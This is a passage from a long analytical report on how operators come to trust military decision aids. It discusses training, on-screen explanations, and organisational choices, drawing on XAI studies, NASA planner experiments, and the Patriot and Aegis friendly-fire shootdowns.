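The test pilots' main reasons for trusting the system did not include any rescue, but rescues may have mattered more to ordinary squadrons. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the favourable press after the system first saved an F-16, in Syria. By September 2016, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the system had saved four lives, and the Air Force had released cockpit footage of one rescue. A rescue addresses only one of the pilots' concerns, whether the system can prevent a crash. Each uneventful flight shows that it doesn't interfere, and such flights are far more common than rescues.

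In the first year of interviews for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) asked operational F-16 pilots about their understanding of the system and about the stories and reputation attached to it. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* modeled acceptance using a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Such interviews and surveys can't show how much trust came from the design and how much from the rescues, because the same pilots heard about both. An air force could find out by briefing some squadrons on the nuisance budget and others on the record of rescues, then comparing how they use the system.

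More trust would not always be better. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision seen in the past. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively. The chevrons could make this worse by showing pilots how much room they have left.

### Describing limitations in advance

A briefing is cheaper than a simulator session, so it is useful to know whether describing an aid's weak points is enough. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK who were not medical experts. Each looked at 15 cases in which an AI system had assessed a skin lesion. The system showed a melanoma score, a score for its own reliability and a map of the image areas that had influenced it most. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its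 accuracy.

Before they started, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the prediction for the same lesion.

The examples made little difference. The warning about distortions affected calibration compared with no examples, but not consistently. The researchers measured how far people's trust in each prediction was from six benchmarks of the system's performance, and the two groups differed significantly on three. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either.

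Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the briefings. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration (how well trust matched performance), and the briefings added about 3%. But some of that difference may come from how they measured calibration. A person who answers "70" every time is perfectly calibrated on a set where the system is right 70% of the time and off by 20 points on a set where it is right half the time, even if they learned nothing from either. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the briefings another 5%.

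The researchers also never told participants the true diagnoses, so participants had no sure way to find out which predictions were wrong. Pilots are often in the same position after a mission, because nobody may ever establish what a distant contact was. People learn poorly from experience without that feedback, and a squadron would have to provide it by reviewing recordings and intelligence reports.

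### Averages, rare failures and a changing enemy

Any reliability figure is an average over past situations, so it can mislead operators when the mix of situations changes. Suppose that the threat-ranking aid flags 90% of hostile aircraft that fly straight at the fighter and 20% of those that cross ahead of it. If 90 of the 100 hostile aircraft in last year's exercises approached directly, the aid flagged 81 of those and 2 of the others, or 83% overall. If an enemy notices the gap and sends 80 of the next 100 on crossing courses, the same software will flag 18 of the direct aircraft and 16 of the crossing ones, or 34% overall.

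Teaching the two figures separately solves this problem whenever failures cluster in conditions that a pilot can recognise, which may be common. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) based an experiment with sixty command-and-control teams on the premise that many failures of real automation are systematic.

Dividing an aid's record by situation leaves fewer cases for estimating each failure rate. An aid that fails on 1% of flights has about a 5% chance of not failing in 300 flights, so 300 flights without a failure can't quite rule out a rate of 1%. If those flights are spread evenly over ten kinds of situation, there are only 30 in each. An aid that fails 10% of the time in one of those situations still has about a 4% chance of showing no failures in its 30 flights. A squadron would have good figures for the situations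 it meets every week but poor ones for those that occur mainly in war.

The enemy also creates conditions in which no one has measured how often the aid fails. Bryant makes a similar point about irregular forces, which change tactics quickly and dress like civilians, so the soldiers who face them have more to learn and less time to learn it. When something new appears, a pilot who knows only the aid's record can do little more than become cautious, but one who knows its rules can still try to predict what it will do.

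### Staging the failures

Supporters of reliability training can answer that engineers can measure how often and where an aid fails before it is used in combat. They can run the aid's own software on thousands of simulated contacts, including jammed and crossing ones, and count the errors in each condition. Instructors can then train pilots in a simulator under the worst of those conditions. Researchers already vary the accuracy of advice in this way. For example, Scielzo and Lin (2025) do so for the control of uncrewed wingmen in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*.

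The figures will be only as accurate as the simulated radar and the simulated enemy. The trainees' trust may not carry over completely to real equipment either. In another identification-device experiment that Bryant describes, differences between the simulated device and real prototypes changed how much people trusted it, but generally not how much they relied on it.

It is harder to decide how often to stage a failure. In the life-support experiment, the aid failed on 2 of 10 faults in training and 3 of 14 in the test, so the failure rates were similar. An aid in service might fail once in a thousand cases. Pilots who have seen it fail one time in five during training may reject good advice, as Pilot C did in the earlier example. An instructor can tell them the real rate and explain that the extra failures are for practice, but the experiment doesn't show whether people can keep the two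 rates separate in their minds. Explaining why the aid failed might also reassure them, though Dzindolet and colleagues found that such explanations can raise trust even when it isn't warranted.

Someone also has to decide which failures to stage. Random trials will reveal the common ones, but an engineer who knows the rules can identify rarer ones directly. Training on reliability therefore still needs people who understand the rules, even if the pilots see only the results.

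## The case for showing reasons at the moment of decision

Both kinds of training require pilots to remember something and apply it under pressure, perhaps months after the course. Another view is that the explanation belongs on the display, next to the recommendation. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, argue that training has limited value for complex systems because initial and refresher courses take so much time and effort. Their example is the flight management system, the computer that airline crews use to plan and fly a route. Crews trained on it still ask why it did something, what it is doing and what it will do next.

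Supporters can add that no course covers the particular case in front of the pilot. In the earlier jamming example, a hostile contact loses its flag because the aid counts the missing closing speed as 0. A pilot who took the course knows the aid does this, but can't tell from a missing flag that it is happening now. A line reading "closing speed: no data" would make this clear, provided the display gives reasons for unflagged contacts too. The display can also show the current threshold, so nobody has to remember what the last software update changed.

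### What the aid is doing, why, and what comes next

Chen and colleagues set out a model of what such a display should contain in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Transparency here means how far the operator can see what an automated system is doing and why. The model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people notice the elements of a situation, interpret them together, and then predict what will happen next. Chen and colleagues match each of these steps with a level of information about the aid. For the airliner in the earlier example, the levels might look like this:

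| Level | Question | What the display might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the aid doing? | Flagging this contact, score 0.78, threshold 0.60 |
| 2 | Why? | Range 0.36, closing speed 0.24, heading 0.18, identification 0 (civil reply received) |
| 3 | What should I expect next? | Score 0.82 in about 22 seconds, at 10 miles, if the speeds and heading stay the same |

The second level is a local explanation. It gives the pilot the result of the classroom arithmetic without the arithmetic.

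The model most relevant to this view does not require all three levels in every situation. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues explain in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Reading the reasons could do harm by delaying the decision. Under the model, a designer can therefore leave the reasons out when a pilot has, for example, four seconds to decide.

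### What pilots did with fuller explanations

In one experiment, fighter pilots used three versions of a display for classifying targets. The first gave them text about the object and no automated help. The second added a class suggested by an automated aid. The third also included graphics showing the sensor values behind the suggestion and historical values, which were themselves uncertain.

The pilots made the most correct classifications with the third version and also gave it the highest trust ratings, which is encouraging for people who want to show reasons. Their confidence in their decisions did not differ between versions, and they reported a slightly higher workload with the third. They took longer with the third version than with the first, but not because of the reasons alone, since the bare suggestion in the second version also slowed them down. The number of correct classifications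 doesn't show whether the pilots caught more of the aid's mistakes or just accepted more of its good suggestions.

NASA's studies used a planner that recommends where an airliner should land when it can't reach its destination. In an earlier simulator study that Ho and colleagues describe, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind. Pilots who chose poorly for this reason tended to crash. Ho and colleagues thought these pilots might have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer.

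In one study, 12 airline pilots viewed six scenarios on presentation slides, with three levels of explanation. The lowest level gave facts such as the weather and runway length. The middle level added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and the highest added reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. Trust rose with each level, although only the difference between the lowest and highest was statistically significant. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons.

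In half of the scenarios, the pilots knew something relevant that the planner did not, such as a passenger's medical emergency. They should therefore have agreed with it less. Ho and colleagues measured how closely each pilot's ranking of the airports matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| | Facts only | Chance of success added | Reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
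| Planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot knew something the planner did not | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the planner had the same information as the pilots, all of the increase in agreement came from showing the figure for the chance of success, and none came from adding reasons. When the planner lacked information, agreement rose only after the display gave reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. In the same scenarios, the match between individual pilots and the group's typical ranking fell from 0.72 with facts only to 0.48 with reasons. None of these changes across the three levels was statistically significant, and each cell of the table rests on an average of 12 rankings, so this concern needs further study before it can be treated as a finding.

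### Is less checking a good sign?

Sadler and colleagues then tested a later version of the planner in a more realistic simulation. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and had to work under time pressure to find landing sites for six aircraft in each of six scenarios. The three levels of explanation were much the same as before. The researchers recorded whether the pilots verified a recommendation by opening the weather report or approach chart behind it, and whether they explored other airports.

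Pilots verified 62% to 65% of recommendations when they had no risk figure and 28% to 44% when they had one. Adding the reasons made no further difference to how often they verified, even though pilots gave the version with reasons their highest trust ratings. The abstract also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more as explanations became fuller, but the paper's statistical test found no significant effect on agreement.

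The fall in checking may reflect good calibration, since these busy pilots saved effort mainly where the planner reported little danger. Once they saw the risk figure, the share of cases in which they explored other airports fell from 74% to 38% for aircraft with a safe option, but stayed at about 75% for aircraft whose best option was still dangerous.

However, the risk figure describes the landing's chance of success, not the planner's reliability. A 95% chance looks the same whether the planner calculated it from a fresh weather report or an old one, and only a pilot who opens the report will notice the difference. Verification fell even for the dangerous landings, from about 65% to between 41% and 44%. The icing display that McGuirl and Sarter tested instead showed an estimate of how well the aid could do its task.

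Whether the time saved by checking less justifies the extra missed errors depends on how often the planner is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 rests on bad weather data and that a check always reveals this. Over 10,000 recommendations, pilots who check 65% will miss 35 errors, and pilots who check 30% will miss 70. The second group makes 3,500 fewer checks, or 100 fewer for each extra error missed. If a check takes 10 seconds, that saves about 17 minutes per extra error. This might be acceptable for an operator with six aircraft in trouble, but it would not be for a pilot deciding whether to fire at an airliner.

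The study by Sadler and colleagues can't settle the matter because every recommendation in it was the best option the planner could find. Participants had no bad advice to reject, so there are no rates of correct rejection to compare.

*Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, a French study by Donnot, Hauret and colleagues, comes closer to combat and assesses reliance by what pilots did. Four Mirage 2000 pilots flew a simulated bombing mission with PathOptim, an AI-based route planner that offered a fast track, a track that avoided enemy missiles as far as possible, and a compromise between the two. New threats appeared during the flight, and the pilots had to refresh the planner to account for them.

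The researchers recorded trust when a pilot used the planner in a situation where it could help, and undertrust when a pilot ignored it in such a situation. They recorded overtrust when a pilot carried on without a needed refresh or consulted the planner about a threat it could not handle. By this measure, the share of events in which a pilot relied on the planner appropriately ranged from 33% to 82%. Each pilot faced only 6 to 13 events, so a single event could change a pilot's score by up to 17 percentage points. All four pilots bombed the target and survived.

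The study did not compare different explanations, so it doesn't show that reasons improve reliance, but it does suggest what fighter pilots might want from a display. Donnot and colleagues recommend showing how far a pilot can depart from a proposed track before it stops being the best one, for example by arriving no more than five seconds late. This is closer to Chen's third level, which covers what will happen next, than to the second, which covers how the planner chose the track.

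### When the advice is wrong

A better test includes some incorrect advice. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to review alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not necessarily drone operators. Each reviewed the same 20 alerts. The detection system had classified 14 of them correctly and 6 incorrectly.

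One group saw only the system's verdict. A second had a dashboard with charts of how each measurement had affected the verdict, what would have changed it, and how the system behaved in general. The third could get the same information by asking questions of a language model, which replied in ordinary prose. Participants decided before and after using their version, so the researchers could use the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

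| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong at first, switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right at first, resisted wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decision correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations made people more accurate overall but much worse at resisting bad advice. Both effects were possible because the system was usually right. Someone who accepted all its advice would have scored 70%. The dashboard group did only slightly better than that, and the conversation group did about the same. If an enemy found a way to make the system wrong more often, these groups would lose much of their advantage.

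Average trust ratings were 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the conversation, so the ratings alone would not have shown the gap between 29% and 11%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the advice easier to accept, while the dashboard's raw data encouraged people to inspect it. That explanation is plausible, but the reported tests compared all three groups at once rather than comparing the two displays directly.

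The experiment may also have been a harder test of explanations than real use. The researchers deliberately included wrong answers with high stated confidence and correct answers with low stated confidence, so that participants could not simply rely on the system's confidence. But the participants were reviewing past events and did not have to decide in seconds, as a pilot would.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US defence research agency DARPA, looked at decisions with no agreed right answer. In it, 263 civilians without medical training were given medical triage scenarios. They chose whom to treat, then saw what a simulated decision-maker had done in a similar case and rated their trust in that decision-maker. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it by default, and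 a third got none.

Explanations had no clear effect on ratings. People without them tended to give lower ratings than people with the button, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and showing the explanation by default instead of hiding it made almost no difference. However, the odds of a higher rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant.

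Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision, but their regression does not support this. The effect of having no explanation did not differ significantly between people who agreed and those who disagreed, and the estimated effect was smaller for those who agreed. The study measured only trust ratings and did not require anyone to accept or reject advice. Its result about agreement is still a concern for cockpit displays, because an aid can correct a pilot's mistake only when it disagrees with the pilot.

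### Explanations as a sign of competence

Many researchers doubt that explanations calibrate trust at all. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and dozens of co-authors (2026) argue that people often treat an explanation as evidence that the system is competent, without judging its content. They base this on an earlier experiment in which people handled the system's wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. If they are right, adding reasons to a display will increase reliance on both good and bad advice, much as the drone study found.

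*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with written explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks but did increase confidence, and a control with uninformative text showed that the increase came from the presence of text, not its content. The judges were language models standing in for human readers, so the study is weak evidence about pilots. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used human participants and found that explanations written by a language model made people feel that they understood a system better and trusted it more, but this does not show that they could tell when the system was wrong.

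Afroogh and colleagues criticize only explanations added afterwards to a complex learned model. Such an explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model or from estimates of which inputs mattered, so it may misdescribe what the original model did. Explanations of learned air-combat agents have this problem, but those of the threat-ranking aid do not, because its four contributions add up exactly to its score. The argument about competence could still apply to the aid, since a true explanation could impress a pilot as much as a false one.

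Other experiments suggest that the content of an explanation can matter. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. People who saw the citations tended to judge correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who did not. If the citations had served only as a sign of competence, they should have made both kinds of claim seem more accurate.

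*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found smaller benefits. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So explanations did no measurable harm here, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

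The benefit may also depend on what the person already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could not solve a problem themselves did better with explanations than with the answer alone. People who already knew the answer could check the system without help. Fighter pilots are experts, but even they can have very little information about a distant radar contact.

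Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), which summarises their work, people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough, or when people have a strong enough reason to check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from other research. In that research, longer explanations raised confidence without helping people spot errors, but explanations that showed where a person's reasoning differed from the system's could help people judge themselves better.

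This suggests that a reason shown in a cockpit is useful if it points to something the pilot can check quickly. A pilot who sees "Identification 0, civil reply received" can compare the reply with a filed flight plan, whereas "Suspicious behaviour" offers nothing the pilot can check quickly. As with the airliner, the check also has to use evidence that the aid has not already counted.

Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test and certify what a system does, much as doctors used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They also favour designs that make the user stop and consider why the advice might be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues similarly propose requiring operators to match the system's claim to the data before acting on it. Such a step might suit the review of a past cyberattack, but a pilot under attack may not have time for it. Peacetime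 certification also can't cover every condition an enemy might create.

### What a display cannot do without training

Even a simple number can mislead someone who hasn't learned what it means. The NASA planner might give a landing a 34% chance of success. Ho and colleagues had to teach their pilots that this did not mean a 66% chance of crashing, because the figure covered only the first attempt and a pilot can often go around and try again. Similarly, a score of 0.78 from the threat-ranking aid looks like a 78% chance that the contact is hostile, but nothing in the formula supports that reading.

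A display is also a poor guide to what the aid leaves out, because a route planned without regard to a threat can look the same as one planned to avoid it. PathOptim did not take account of soldiers with rocket launchers. Donnot and colleagues told the pilots about the planner's limitations before the flight, then included such soldiers in the mission to test whether the pilots realised that the planner was useless against them. A designer could add a warning for each known gap, but the list would soon be too long to read in flight.

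Time limits what any display can explain. A pilot reading about four words a second would spend three of the four available seconds on a 12-word reason. Training can shorten the message, because a pilot who knows the weights needs to see only the unusual contribution, such as a missing closing speed, rather than all four for every contact. Someone who has never learned the rule would need a longer message to understand why that contribution matters.

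The fighter pilots who tested the classification aid seem to have expected something similar. They generally thought it would help them make better, faster and more confident decisions, but only after more training with it.

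## The case that individual training is not enough

Courses and displays are both meant to improve the operator's judgement, but people who study military accidents often put more weight on decisions others made long before the operator sat down at the console. Those decisions determine what the aid does if nobody intervenes, how broad its criteria are, who staffs the console and what orders they are given. An operator who has learned every rule may still have only seconds to act, no radio link to headquarters and instructions to trust the machine.

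The main evidence comes from two American air-defence systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's shipboard Aegis. CSET compares them because they do much the same job under different policies. Crews of both have mistakenly shot down aircraft.

### From a track to a target

Both systems start with a track, which is the radar's running record of one object's position and movement. They combine its location and speed with any electronic emissions and with any transponder reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. From these they can produce an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile, and then an engagement. CSET sets out how much of this work each system can take over:

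| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Crew assigns the identity | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| System assigns the identity | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine, with separate doctrines for sending IFF queries and deleting false tracks |
| System picks out threats, crew fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| System fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

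A "doctrine" in Aegis is a rule that the crew switches on, with parameters such as the area it covers. A hypothetical doctrine might label as hostile any track within 40 miles that approaches the ship at more than 400 knots and sends no IFF reply. Crews can activate the three identification doctrines separately or together. A ship near an airway could therefore let the system send queries and delete tracks caused by weather, while sailors assign identities themselves.

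*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

Neither system in the last row of the table is strictly a decision aid, and a crew that does nothing has accepted the advice. The choice of mode therefore determines what happens whenever the crew is busy, unsure or too slow.

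The Army reversed its guidance on Patriot's automatic mode. According to Hawley, the contractor adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because such missiles leave too little time for people to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with the results, and by 2002, CSET reports, its guidance made automatic engagement the default.

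### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began descending towards its base, a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the battery's own radar would have been the target. The system queried the track and got no reply. The track now met all the classification criteria, and the crew fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

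The criteria covered the flight profile, other characteristics and the lack of an IFF reply. They were very broad because the designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A friendly aircraft making an ordinary descent met them if its transponder did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

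The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft also used. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace that could have shown them two Tornados flying home. The planners who wrote the return procedures had also not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries.

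According to the ministry's summary, the crew were fully trained and had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats but had not focused on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The summary does not record whether the crew knew how broad the criteria were. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

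Accounts differ on how much of the decision the crew made. The ministry calls the battery "autonomous", but it means that the battery had no link to headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide, which suggests that a person had to approve the launch. CSET also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier review of how the Army handled the human side of the system, puts the time at less than 10 seconds, and Hawley's 2017 account implies that Patriot was in automatic mode. The difference matters for the argument about training because a crew can use what it knows about the criteria if it has a minute, but mostly can't in 10 seconds.

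US Central Command also investigated, and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For those who blame the organisation, this is the most telling finding, because two friendly airmen died even though the crew did what the Army had taught them to do.

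### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's supposed position, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

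Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not cancelled the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias.

A crew could learn in a minute that a ready launcher in automatic mode will fire at whatever the system has classified as a ballistic missile. But the procedure that made this rule dangerous was one that commanders introduced during the war, as a safety measure. A course that ended before the war could have taught the rule, but not that a preparatory order would now trigger it.

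The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war. No operator had learned anything new about the system, yet reliance on its advice to fire had dropped to zero. The policy would have been dangerous if more enemy missiles had arrived, because crews often have too little time to ask for permission before engaging one.

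### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements clearly succeeded and one probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

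These figures show how little a flag would be worth even from a very accurate system. Suppose that the system caught all 9 missiles and wrongly flagged one sortie in 1,000. That error rate is invented, but it would look excellent in a test report. The system would raise 41 false flags and 9 real ones, so only 18% of its flags would be real. (Hawley also gives a figure of 18%, but for something else: 2 of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft.)

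The share could be even lower for the kind of flag the Tornado received. All nine attacks the board counted were by ballistic missiles, whereas the Tornado crew died because the system had labelled their aircraft an anti-radiation missile.

Suppose the Patriot crews are as good as Pilot B in the earlier example, who accepted 95% of good advice and rejected 60% of bad advice. They would still engage about 16 of the 41 friendly aircraft. To engage only two, the number Patriot actually shot down, they would have to reject 95% of the bad advice, with a minute or less for each decision.

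Engineers could achieve as much by changing a parameter. If tighter criteria cut false flags to one in 10,000 sorties, about 4 would remain, and 69% of all flags would be real. Crews as good as Pilot B would then engage one or two friendly aircraft. Both remedies can be used together, and their effects multiply, but tighter criteria help every crew, including tired and inexperienced ones. However, they may also cause the system to miss a real missile of an unexpected type.

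The default mode matters in a similar way. Suppose the crews have time to judge only half of the original 50 flags. In automatic mode, the system fires on the other half, which would contain about 20 friendly aircraft and 4 or 5 missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires on none of them, so the aircraft survive and the missiles get through. The crews know the same things in both cases. Which mode is better depends on what is in the sky, and a commander can judge that better than an operator with one minute.

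The Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also asked for safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems and a repair of the encrypted IFF mode. That mode had already performed badly in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

### What the Army taught its crews

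After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how they had happened. He worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley's team traced the problem past the operators to the system's development and the Army's training and staffing. Several operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct this, and operator training and procedures never covered it. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both at the battery and at battalion headquarters. FlightGlobal describes the operators who shot down the Tornado as newly trained, which is compatible with the British finding that they were fully trained.

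The best-known criticism of the Patriot crews' preparation is that it emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Hawley attributes this criticism to the Army's own board of inquiry, which also judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, as a routine to master, and evaluated them only on whether they performed the drills satisfactorily.

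Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. An operator who always presses "confirm" delays the system's action without exercising any judgement. This also limits what official requirements for human control can achieve. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered such a requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

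He also doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this job would be. People are poor at watching a reliable system for hours and then taking over within seconds. Vane described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Teaching operators the rules would give them a basis for judgment in that last minute, but it would not keep them alert through the hours before it.

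Hawley has a stake in this argument. He had opposed using the automatic mode since 1992, when he wrote a paper that the Army ignored, and the shootdowns proved him right. But he also criticizes his own profession. He reviewed 20 years of assessments by the Army's human-factors specialists and found no discussion of the loss of human control or the need for more expert operators. He also found that officials often dismissed problems in tests as training issues for instructors to fix later, which the instructors mostly never did. Officials can thus use the promise of training to avoid fixing the machine.

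### The Vincennes

The Navy also had a disaster, which began with correct data. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

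The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The airliner flew directly towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The captain had less than five minutes to decide.

His crew made two important mistakes. First, an operator detected an IFF reply with a military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced the contact as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the area around the airfield, and this setting did not automatically follow the target as it moved, so the equipment may have picked up another aircraft near the airfield.

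The second mistake was about altitude. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a member of the team reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly, and the investigators could not explain the misreading.

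Three other people on watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, although it is not clear that they reached this conclusion independently. If four people each misread an altitude one time in ten, all four will be wrong together once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in ten if three of them repeat what the first one said. An Aegis engagement involves several qualified sailors, while two people in a van ran a Patriot engagement in 2003, but extra staff only help if they look at the data for themselves.

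CSET treats the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to take this in. The chairman's review contradicts this, pointing out that Aegis was never meant to identify the type of aircraft and left that to human judgement. Aegis did provide correct sensor data, including the altitude, but nothing in the review suggests that the crew saw the correct altitude and refused to believe it. They seem to have misread it under stress. This is a different failure from under-reliance, and teaching the crew to trust Aegis might not have prevented it.

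The chairman did not think that either mistake decided the outcome. The crew had designated the contact "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and he argued that the captain would have had to treat it the same way without the false identification. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* the year before, the Navy had revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains need not wait for an attacker to fire first. The chairman was defending his own service and placed the main responsibility on Iran, so his view that the errors made little difference should be treated with some caution. But if he was right, the rules of engagement did more to cause the shootdown than any operator's misreading.

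His recommendations were mostly about design and organisation. He wanted the Navy to consider showing on the large display whether a contact was climbing or descending, to make target designation more formal near civilian traffic, and to have senior officers confirm important reports before the captain acted on them.

### Comparing the Army with the Navy

CSET concludes that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions and the Navy to favour human ones, and that both approaches carry risks. The contrast in modes and staffing is well documented, but the evidence on training is thinner. CSET's main source for the Navy's sceptical attitude is a manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

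The manual also resembles Patriot's software more than one might expect. It warns sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells them to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume the contact is an enemy, so a Navy officer following the manual could also have shot down the Tornado.

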